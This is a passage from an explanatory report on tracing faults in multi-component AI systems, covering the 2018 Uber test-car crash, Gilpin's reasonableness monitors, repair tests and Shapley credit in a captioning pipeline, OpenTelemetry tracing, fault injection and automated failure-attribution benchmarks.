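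*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) starts from the Berkeley research. It argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI must work together as a high-reliability organization, with the AI helping to detect anomalies and near misses. It also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't achieve this. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) follows Leveson in treating safety as something designers can control and as a property of the whole system, including its users and managers.

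These works argue mainly from theory and from accidents in other industries, and none measures how often AI pipelines fail through interaction. Perrow's pessimism seems most justified for agents that act on the world faster than anyone can check. It is less convincing for the refund assistant, because when the filter deletes a sentence from an answer, the shop could hold that answer until an employee has read it. This would loosen the coupling but slow the reply.

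## The 2018 Uber test-car death: a crash explained by its parts

Uber also relied on an employee to catch its software's mistakes. An operator sat behind the wheel of each self-driving test car to take over when the software failed. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Neither the software nor the operator braked for her in time.

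The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car's software registered and did in the last seconds before the impact.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Uber's software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from this label and the object's earlier positions. For instance, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane and that anything labeled "other" would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions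 and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and standing still |
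| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way; emergency, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's way; the delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
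| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left. A few consecutive positions would have shown this, but the software disregarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. When it kept a label long enough to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. The car slowed slightly from 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

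The software could label people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians and, as long as the label stayed the same, predict from their movement that they would cross. It didn't assume that crossing was their goal. KPBS (2019) slightly understated the software's capability when it summarized the problem as a failure to recognize a jaywalking pedestrian.

Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software allowed, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe.

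The operator was looking towards the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### Changing one thing at a time

Tests, simulations and calculations suggest what would have happened if one thing had been different.

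| Change | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | Two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or soften it | NTSB's analysis of sight lines and braking tests |
| Volvo's own emergency braking stays on | No collision in 17 of 20 variations; under 10 mph in the other three | Volvo's simulation, assuming ideal sensors |
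| The car runs Uber's software of September 2018 | Braking starts more than four seconds before the original impact; no collision | Uber's simulation |
| The software brakes at once, within its existing limits | Impact at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 | A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures |

Both companies had an interest in the results of their simulations. Volvo's result has some independent support, because Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle and found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. Uber's simulation doesn't isolate the effect of remembering earlier positions, since the September software included other changes.

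The last row may be surprising, because the one-second delay sounds like the obvious culprit. The car was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the delay began, and Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Removing the delay would therefore have helped only moderately. Uber later raised that limit fourfold as well, and with both changes the car would have hit Herzberg at a little over 20 mph. (The calculation ignores the time the brakes take to respond.)

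At least three changes would thus probably have saved Herzberg's life, so naming a single cause involves a choice. The NTSB chose the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

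### Parts that followed their design

The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Radar and lidar both detected Herzberg, and the path predictor applied its rules to the labels it received. The braking software waited one second, as Uber intended. Volvo's emergency braking was off, as Uber and Volvo had arranged for whenever Uber's software was driving. They did this because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

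The labels were wrong, but Uber expected errors in a system under development and relied on the operator to catch them. The operator is the clear exception to the pattern, because using a phone broke Uber's rules.

Each part also lacked information that another part had. The path predictor did not use positions that the sensors had recorded seconds earlier. A camera recorded the operator looking down, but this footage was for supervisors, who rarely watched it. The braking software therefore had no information about whether the operator was paying attention when it waited for her to act.

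Knowledge was also divided among Uber's staff. Trainers taught operators to expect jaywalkers and used motorized dummies to simulate pedestrians, yet the software did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. This may be an example of structural secrecy, although the NTSB does not report whether the software's designers knew what the trainers taught. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, Uber removed the second employee from its cars because a new tablet made it easier for one person to monitor the road and note unusual events.

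### How the NTSB could tell the story

Federal law lets the NTSB subpoena testimony and records, while outside investigators of AI laboratories generally have to negotiate access. Companies also have less reason to fear the NTSB than a prosecutor, because it investigates to prevent further accidents, does not assign fault or liability, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

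Uber gave the investigators a large set of recordings and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, lists three members of the group that studied the software: an NTSB investigator, who chaired it, and one senior employee each from Uber and Volvo. Including company employees brings in people who understand the system, but their employers have a stake in the findings. The NTSB could check Uber's data on the car's motion against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed. The labels and predicted paths existed only in Uber's data, so the NTSB could not check them the same way.

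The investigators also needed several records to check what people told them. The operator said her personal phone had been in her purse, but video shows her placing a phone in the console before the drive. She also said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log shows no interaction during the last 19 minutes.

Recordings can also be misleading. Herzberg becomes visible in the car's forward-facing video only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look nearly unavoidable. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggested. A police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

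The NTSB does not explain why the software chose those labels. In one passage it attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk, which fits poorly with its statement elsewhere that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks. The NTSB explains much better how the labels affected the rest of the system.

### The operator's plea and the moral crumple zone

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, the case never went to trial, where a court might have examined how the software's design contributed to the crash.

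A person in this position can become a "moral crumple zone", a term used by Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to the comparison published by EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography in industry.

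The operator fits this description only partly. According to the NTSB, she had enough control to prevent the crash. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She was not blameless, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly. In studies of automation, people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, and she had completed this route 73 times.

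Uber also had evidence that operators weren't always attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, mostly by checking video after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, accused the operator of "automation complacency", and accused Uber's management of it too, for deciding that a second person was no longer necessary. Uber could change the software, the staffing and the supervision, but the operator, who could change only her own behavior, was the one convicted of a crime.

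### Gilpin's committee of parts

The NTSB assembled its account after Herzberg's death, whereas Leilani Gilpin, now at the University of California, Santa Cruz, proposed that a car's parts should explain themselves to one another while it is driving. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), a doctoral thesis at MIT, compares the parts to a human committee. The members can see each other's work, so together they can correct a colleague's mistake, and a supervisor sets their goals. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) gives the proposal its later name. Gilpin's slides for a talk with the same title add that after a failure, the members' observations can be combined into a story.

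The system works in three steps:

1. Software translates each part's output into short symbolic statements in a shared language, such as "object 4, moving, true".
2. A "reasonableness monitor" for each part checks these statements against common-sense rules and gives a verdict with reasons.
3. A synthesizer compares the reasons. If they conflict, it uses a ranked list of priorities to decide which part to trust.

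An early version of the monitor checked whether descriptions of scenes were reasonable. Given "a mailbox crosses the street", it looked up "mailbox" in a database of common knowledge, found that a mailbox can't move on its own, and judged the description unreasonable. If the description added "in a hurricane", the monitor accepted it, because a hurricane can push a mailbox.

Gilpin's driving example is a simplified version of the Uber crash in which the car has three parts. The vision system labels the same object as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn. Its monitor finds only a shared location to reconcile these labels, so it recommends discounting them. The lidar reports a large moving object, and its monitor rates the report as reasonable. The third part, called "tactics", covers steering, brakes and power, and reports that the car has been moving fast and straight ahead.

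The synthesizer's highest priority is the safety of passengers. Gilpin defines this with two rules, in which *s* and *t* are successive moments:

- The passenger is safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction from *s* to *t* and no object is a threat at either moment.
- An object is a threat if it is moving, near the car and large.

The object in the lidar data meets all three conditions for a threat, so the passenger-safety goal fails. The synthesizer therefore gives the lidar priority over the vision system and outputs "The best option is to veer and slow down," along with a note that the car is going too fast to stop suddenly. An engineer can trace this advice back through the rules to the statements in the lidar's output.

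The Tempe crash differed somewhat from this account. Gilpin worked from the NTSB's preliminary report, which described the changing labels in less detail than the final one. According to the final report, the changing labels came from the lidar data, so a synthesizer would have had no steady lidar label to prefer. Uber's software also treated Herzberg as standing still after most label changes, so Gilpin's threat rule would not have applied at those moments if it had used the software's own estimate of her movement. A monitor could still have helped by detecting that one object's label kept changing from vehicle to something else and back, and by keeping the object's earlier positions.

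The threat rule has the opposite problem in ordinary traffic. Taken literally, it treats every truck in the next lane as a threat, since a truck is large, near and moving. Uber had introduced its one-second delay to avoid this kind of false alarm. A usable rule would have to consider where the object is going, which Uber's software got wrong.

### How well it worked

Gilpin had no access to the car's data, so colleagues helped simulate the crash. Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* reports that they repeated the simulation three times to make sure the results were consistent. The simulator couldn't show a pedestrian walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the lidar data by hand to reflect the bicycle's length. The simulation demonstrated the system on a case it had been designed around, and three runs of the same scenario provide little evidence of how it would perform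 in others.

A larger test used nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings in which people had labeled the objects. Gilpin gave about half the objects in each snapshot a wrong label or a distorted size, then measured how often the system correctly distinguished the altered objects from the others. Over ten runs on 18,538 labeled objects, the system was right 93.5% of the time with the safety priorities, 88.9% when it always preferred the same part, and 85.6% without a synthesizer.

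Reconciling the parts' reports therefore helped, at least with errors Gilpin had inserted. The false alarms are more worrying. They made up 4.8% of all judgments, but only about half the objects were unaltered, so the system must have wrongly flagged nearly 10% of those. One snapshot contains 69 labeled objects. At that rate, the system would raise six or seven false alarms even if every label were correct.

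People also have to write the rules and rank the priorities. For one version of the monitor, a script extracted 221 rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual, and Gilpin reduced them to 90. The common-sense database also introduces errors. One monitor accepted "a hamburger crossing the street" because the database classified a hamburger as food and food as an animal. Its explanation was that a hamburger "is an animal that can move on its own". Of 100 test descriptions, the monitor misjudged 18, and Gilpin traced 14 of those errors to the database.

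Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate how convincing the monitors' explanations were, and the average rating was 3.94 out of 5. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, these ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The monitors receive only a part's output, not the workings of the neural network that produced it. When a monitor flags a set of labels as unreasonable, its explanation may justify distrusting the labels, but it doesn't show why the network produced them.

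A more recent approach tests causes directly, which comes closer to a faithful account of a failure than asking whether an output seems reasonable. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal theory for identifying what caused a particular event. It applies this theory to failures of a simple autonomous car controlled by a neural network, and offers two algorithms, one that favors the best explanation and one that favors speed.

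### From cars to language models

It is unclear whether anyone has built Gilpin's full architecture around a language-model assistant. In 2023 Gilpin was extending it to other kinds of robots and to combinations of neural networks with symbolic reasoning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a similar approach, apparently developed independently. Its monitors use language models to check whether a driving model's written reasoning matches the path it plans. The monitors do not need a hand-built rule for every situation, but their verdicts are also the output of a model.

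The monitor's score depended heavily on the information it received. On a scale where 1 means no missed inconsistencies and no false alarms, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 when it had only the coordinates of the planned path and 0.82 when it also had the car's position relative to the lanes. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.71 with the lane information, higher than Opus 5.5 without it.

In the refund example, a monitor could compare the customer's question with the rewritten search and report that "refurbished" was missing. A second monitor could report that the filter had deleted a warning containing the same word. A synthesizer with both reports could withhold the answer before the customer relied on it. With Gilpin's method, someone at the shop would first have to write a rule that a product's condition matters. A language model might not need that rule, but the shop would have to give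 it the rewritten search and the deleted warning.

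## Repairing an image-captioning pipeline one part at a time

A monitor like Gilpin's judges whether a part's output looks reasonable. To test whether the part caused a failure, engineers can replace its output with a correct one, rerun everything that comes after it and see whether the final result improves. Parikh and Zitnick had already put people in place of software components in 2011 to find the weakest one. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed this into a method for predicting which improvements would help a system most. They tried it on a program that writes captions for photographs and has three machine-learning components:

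- A visual detector lists words for what is in the photo, each with a confidence score. It has a vocabulary of 1,000 words.
- A language model, much simpler than today's, turns the words into 500 candidate captions. It has no access to the photo.
- A reranker compares the candidates with the photo and picks one.

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate the captions of 1,000 photos. Workers then corrected the output of each component. They added words to the detector's lists and removed others, deleted candidate captions that made no sense or read badly, and chose the best caption from the reranker's top ten. After each correction, the researchers ran the remaining components and had workers rate the new captions.

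| Repair | Satisfactory captions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three components | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the reranker, but the experiment showed the opposite. The full set of repairs and ratings cost $1,850.

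### When a repair does harm

Correcting the activities on the detector's list made the captions slightly worse. The net loss was only 7 captions in 1,000, which could be chance, but the average ratings for language and common sense fell too. Individual photos show how a better input can produce a worse caption. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When workers deleted the word, the caption got worse because the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses a low probability and produced a caption that mentioned a person instead. For another photo, a corrected list of activities led to the caption "A woman holding an office".

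If engineers tune a later component to compensate for an earlier one's errors, fixing the earlier one can introduce new errors. A developer who tested only the detector would have seen its word lists improve and had no reason to suspect the captions were getting worse.

The small gain from repairing the language model may understate its faults, because workers could delete its bad captions but could not write the ones it had failed to produce. For one photo, "horse" was on the detector's list both before and after the repair, yet none of the candidate captions described the unusual scene. The reranker's gain was similarly limited, because for 19.2% of the photos most workers found no good caption in the top ten. A repair test measures the effect of one repair, and a different repair to the same component might improve the system much more.

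### Which photos fail

Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) used the same photos and corrections in *Towards Accountable AI* to describe when the system fails. Their tool, Pandora, groups photos by topic and trains a decision tree for each group. Each tree predicts whether people will find a caption satisfactory from the answers to a series of simple questions, such as whether the detector was confident about the words in the caption.

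Satisfaction varied widely by topic, with 100% for photos of vegetables and 45.5% for a group dominated by men with phones and ties. These figures are rough because the 30 topics averaged only about 33 photos each. A single decision tree for all topics, using workers' lists of what each photo contained, predicted satisfaction correctly 59.7% of the time, barely better than always guessing "satisfactory". Separate trees for each topic reached 75.6%. Trees that used only the system's own signals did at least as well, so a system could in principle warn users about doubtful captions without human help.

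The word "cat" was one of the most informative signals. The detector reported a cat in 20% of the photos, but only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of these detections were false. A false detection may have caused a bad caption, or the photo may have confused the detector in other ways too. To find out, an engineer would have to delete "cat" from the list and rerun the rest of the pipeline.

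*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) considers Pandora effective at finding features that predict failure, but notes that Pandora depends on an algorithm to form meaningful groups. The paper recommends complementing it with user reports, which can reveal kinds of failure that the test photos don't include.

### Dividing the credit

The effect of repairing part *i* is

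Eᵢ = Q(part *i* repaired) − Q(nothing repaired)

where Q is the quality of the whole system's output. In the captioning experiment, the effects of the three components add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing them all. The components interacted strongly on some photos, but this made little difference to the total.

The effects of separate repairs may not add up to the effect of making them together. Suppose a captioning system has a quality score of 50. Repairing only the detector lowers the score to 48, because engineers have tuned the ranker to the detector's usual mistakes. Repairing only the ranker raises it to 55, and repairing both raises it to 70. The separate effects of −2 and +5 add up to +3, but the joint effect is +20.

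In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. Applied to the pipeline, his method assigns each part the average change in score from repairing it, taken over every order in which engineers could repair the parts.

| Order of repairs | Change from repairing the detector | Change from repairing the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, then ranker | 48 − 50 = −2 | 70 − 48 = +22 |
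| Ranker, then detector | 70 − 55 = +15 | 55 − 50 = +5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +6.5 | +13.5 |

The two values add up to 20. Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets a few reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the total, that parts that contribute equally get equal shares, and that a part that never makes a difference gets nothing. But these are conditions for sharing credit fairly, and meeting them doesn't show which part was at fault. Here the two repairs together gain 17 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value gives half of this bonus to each part, but an equal split doesn't follow from the four measured scores.

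The values can also mislead someone deciding what to fix. The detector gets +6.5, but repairing it alone would make the system worse. The values depend on how engineers count the parts. If they count the ranker as two modules, and repairing one without the other has no effect, the detector's value falls from 6.5 to about 3.7, although the system is the same. Reporting all four scores is more useful.

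Single repairs can also miss a fault. If two faults are each enough to spoil an answer, repairing either one alone changes nothing, and neither part appears faulty. The opposite problem may have occurred in a caption that Nushi and colleagues examined, which mentioned a blender that was not in the photo. The detector had given "blender" a low score of 0.57, the language model had put it into an implausible sentence, and the reranker had picked that sentence. Fixing any one of the three components might have prevented the mistake, in which case single repairs would credit each component with the full improvement.

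### What a repair test needs today

Putting "refurbished" back into the refund assistant's search query is a repair test of this kind. To run it, an engineer first needs a trace that links each step from one component to the next. Without those links, a log may show that at 10:02 a rewriter produced "headphones refund" and a filter deleted a sentence, but not that both events belonged to the same customer's request.

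The engineer also needs the versions of the prompts, models, filter rules and search index in use at the time. If the shop has updated its returns pages since the complaint, a correct answer on the rerun may be due to the update. A shop can keep old copies of its own prompts, but it depends on its provider to keep an old model available.

With stored intermediate outputs, the engineer can start at the component under test and keep everything before it fixed. The engineer also needs software that can replay the later components without repeating actions in the real world. If the assistant can issue refunds, the replay should use the payment system's recorded response instead of paying the customer again. Recorded responses aren't always enough. If the query now contains "refurbished", the original search results no longer apply, so the replay has to search a copy of the old index.

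### What the standard trace records

Many developers record traces with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software. Each operation is recorded as a "span", with identifiers that link it to the other spans in a trace. For calls to AI models, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature, the random seed and the number of tokens. In OpenTelemetry's example, a developer requests `gpt-4` and the response comes from `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version. A difference between the two model fields could also reveal a fallback to another model.

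Instrumentation records the fields that matter most for a repair test (the messages sent to the model, its replies and the system instructions) only if a developer turns this on. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. With the default fields, the shop's trace would show how many tokens the model wrote, but not the deleted warning. The shop would also have to add a span for the filter, because the filter is its own code.

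OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, recent versions added spans for retrieval and workflows, which a compound system needs, but as of May there was no public timetable for a stable version. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions then moved to a separate repository, which had no official release by August 21. They were still in development in October. Fngi (2026) warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* that when an update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name can lose part of its data without showing an error. An engineer might then conclude that a component never ran when only a field name had changed.

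Tracing is nevertheless becoming easier. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that lets developers send traces from its platform to their existing monitoring tools. Adding OpenTelemetry to each new AI framework still takes substantial engineering time, but *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes a trial in which AI agents do much of this work and engineers review it.

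Privacy is a harder problem because a useful replay needs the text that a careful developer avoids storing. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, recommends keeping prompts out of traces by default. That is sensible for routine monitoring, but a shop that follows this advice can't replay the customer's complaint unless it keeps the text somewhere else. It could store the text separately for a few weeks with restricted access, or ask the customer for permission to use the conversation. If it only begins recording after a complaint, it has to wait for the failure to happen again. (European law also requires some operators to keep records, as a later section explains.)

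### Damaging the input on purpose

Repair tests need someone to supply the correct output. Fault injection avoids this by damaging an input and observing which components behave differently. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, applied it to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. In that system, an object detector finds things like signals and speed signs and passes some of them to five specialized classifiers, one of which reads the speed limit on a sign.

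Researchers added artificial fog, snow, blur and noise to photographs of railways and ran the system on the clean and damaged versions. Software recorded each component's inputs and outputs. The researchers then checked whether the components followed simple rules. For example, the detector should not find new objects in the fog, and a classifier should give the same label as it did for the clean version. Each component's score depends on how often it broke its rules when the whole system failed the check.

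| Damage to the image | Object detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 |

The detector had the highest score for every kind of damage tested. But the scores are hard to interpret as shares of the blame. Chowdhury and D'Souza define them so that they should add up to 1 for each kind of damage, yet they add up to 0.85 for fog and about 0.10 for impulse noise. The three remaining classifiers don't account for the difference, because they never ran and have scores of zero.

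The method can also attribute one component's failure to another. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the system never calls the speed-sign classifier, and the scoring procedure counts the missing call against the classifier too. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their results as correlations, not causes. An engineer could use a repair test to find out which component failed, by running the system on the foggy photo but giving the classifier the sign's position from the clean one. If the classifier then reads the sign correctly, the problem was in the detector.

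The rules also check consistency rather than correctness, so a classifier passes if it reads 80 as 30 in both clear weather and fog. Fault injection is therefore better for finding fragile components before a failure than for explaining one afterward.

### How a small change spreads

Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, measured how changes travel through two AI pipelines that companies use in practice. For each connection, they compared pairs of runs and calculated

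σ = average of (change in the later component's output ÷ change in the earlier component's output)

A connection amplifies changes if its σ is above 1 and dampens them if its σ is below 1. Multiplying the σ values along a path gives an estimate of the path's overall effect. For example, if one connection doubles a change and the next halves it, the change arrives at its original size. In one pipeline, this estimate was within about 4% of the measured effect.

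Between the component that rewrites the user's question and the search, σ, which is an average, was 1.13, but the median was 0.65. Most changes shrank, while a minority grew, some about sevenfold. Changing a single word in the query could bring up different documents, as when the refund assistant's rewriter dropped "refurbished".

In the other pipeline, a reranker's output changed about nine times as much as that of the planning model before it. Some of this was probably the reranker's own variability, which Nilayam and Nayak could not separate out for this pipeline. The component that wrote the final answer absorbed most of the variation, with σ at 0.34. The reranker would have passed a test on its own, but in the pipeline it added a lot of variation with little visible benefit, so the team tried removing it. Nilayam and Nayak report that the answers became better and more consistent, but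 give no figures for quality.

They also changed the rewriter's instructions and reran the pipeline. It took a different path, for instance by using different tools, in 37.5% of these runs, compared with 12.9% of ordinary repeated runs. This suggests a large effect, but the comparison may exaggerate it because they had selected the 115 questions for the changed runs as already close to a change of path, whereas the 12.9% comes from a broader sample of 500.

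### Randomness and the price of certainty

The ordinary repeated runs differed often enough to concern anyone who relies on replay. Nilayam and Nayak set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed, which should make a model as repeatable as possible, yet at least one component's output differed in 92.4% of pairs with the same input. Many of the differences may have been trivial changes of wording, but the 12.9% that took a different path are more serious, because the replay may then call components for which the original trace has no stored output. Even at these settings, a provider's servers can give slightly different results depending on the hardware and the other requests they are processing.

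As with Anthropic's intermittent compiler fault, an engineer therefore can't conclude much from one successful rerun after a repair. Suppose the refund assistant answers the headphones question correctly in 50% of reruns without a repair and 70% with one. The engineer needs about 46 reruns of each version before this difference reaches two standard errors. Testing the assistant's four parts one at a time then takes 230 reruns, including the 46 without a repair, and testing every combination takes 736. For a system with ten parts, testing every combination would take about 47,000 reruns.

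Software can do these reruns overnight, but each one costs money, and somebody has to write the correct output for each part and judge the answers. The captioning experiment needed human workers for both. A language model could now do some of this work, although its judgments would introduce new errors. Most teams will want to narrow down which parts may be at fault before running these tests, and a language model that reads the trace may be able to suggest a single step to test.

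## Automated failure attribution: asking a second model which step went wrong

To narrow down what to test, researchers have tried giving the log of a failed run to a second language model, called a judge, and asking it which step went wrong. They call this automated failure attribution.

Zhang and colleagues introduced automated failure attribution in 2025 with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles exchange messages to complete a task. Experts labeled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Logs from automatically assembled teams of agents average about nine steps, while those from a hand-built system average about 29.

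Zhang and colleagues tried three methods:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads from the beginning, decides after each step whether it was the decisive error, and stops at the first yes.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

A step-by-step judge has to decide whether each step is the mistake without knowing what happens later. Binary search takes only five questions for a 32-step log, but it can't recover from a wrong answer. A judge that picks the correct half 80% of the time would reach the correct step in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of such logs.

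The judges were much better at naming the agent than the step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites scores on Who&When of 51.1 to 54.3% for the agent and 12.5 to 13.5% for the step. A random guess finds the step about 11% of the time in a nine-step log and 3% in a 29-step log.

### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on part of Who&When. Judging by the reported percentages, the test used 63 short logs and 28 long ones, and Opus 5 named the right step in 42 of the 91, or 46%. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long logs by 39% to 36%, a difference of one log. Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of its labels in training.

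Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a new benchmark of 220 failed runs with much fuller records. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failures that researchers caused on purpose. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 128 of these failures.

| Benchmark | Errors | Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Natural | GPT-4o | 51–54% | 13% |
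| Who&When, short logs | Natural | Opus 5 | 67% | 51% |
| Who&When, long logs | Natural | Opus 5 | 82% | 36% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | GPT-4o, with full traces | 66% | 30% |
| *Who&When Pro* | Planted | Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 67% |

Only the Who&When rows are roughly comparable, because the benchmarks differ in log length, in what the judge can read, and in how researchers determined the right answer. Sonnet 5.5's 67% on planted errors therefore doesn't show that it would beat Opus 5 on naturally occurring ones. TraceElephant's 30% also comes from a model several generations old.

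### Two definitions of the responsible step

Researchers also disagree about what the judge should look for. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if a run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success:

t_fix = min { t : Ω(τ with step t corrected) = 1 }

Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step after which every continuation fails:

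t_lost = min { t : Ω(τ≤t ⊕ τ′) = 0 for every possible continuation τ′ }

Here τ≤t is the run up to and including step t, and ⊕ joins it to a continuation.

An invented ten-step run shows the difference. A customer emails an online shop asking it to send a pair of headphones to a new address.

| Step | What happens | Would correcting it save the run? | Can a later step still save it? |
|---|---|---|---|
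| 1 | The planner divides up the work | No error to correct | Yes |
| 2 | The email reader finds the new address | No error to correct | Yes |
| 3 | The account agent puts the old address on the label | Yes | Yes |
| 4–6 | Other agents reserve the stock, choose a box and book a courier | No error to correct | Yes |
| 7 | The checker overlooks the wrong address and releases the parcel | Yes | No |
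| 8–10 | Other agents get a tracking number, write a confirmation and send it | No error to correct | No |

The account agent is at fault at step 3 under the first definition, and the checker is at fault at step 7 under the second. Chen and colleagues choose the checker deliberately, because they consider a mistake recoverable as long as a later component has the job of catching it. In the refund failure, the query rewriter is at fault under the first definition and the output filter is at fault under the second, since the model's warning could still have helped the customer until the filter deleted it.

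Neither definition is easy to apply. If the planner had written "use the address in the email" at step 1, the order would also have arrived, so annotators using the first definition have to decide that leaving this out was not an error. The second definition requires them to rule out every continuation in which the order arrives. Language models choose their words partly at random, so until the parcel leaves, such a continuation is nearly always possible by luck.

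Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, use probabilities instead. They define V(hₜ) as the chance that the system succeeds if it resumes after step t, and measure how far each step lowers it:

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

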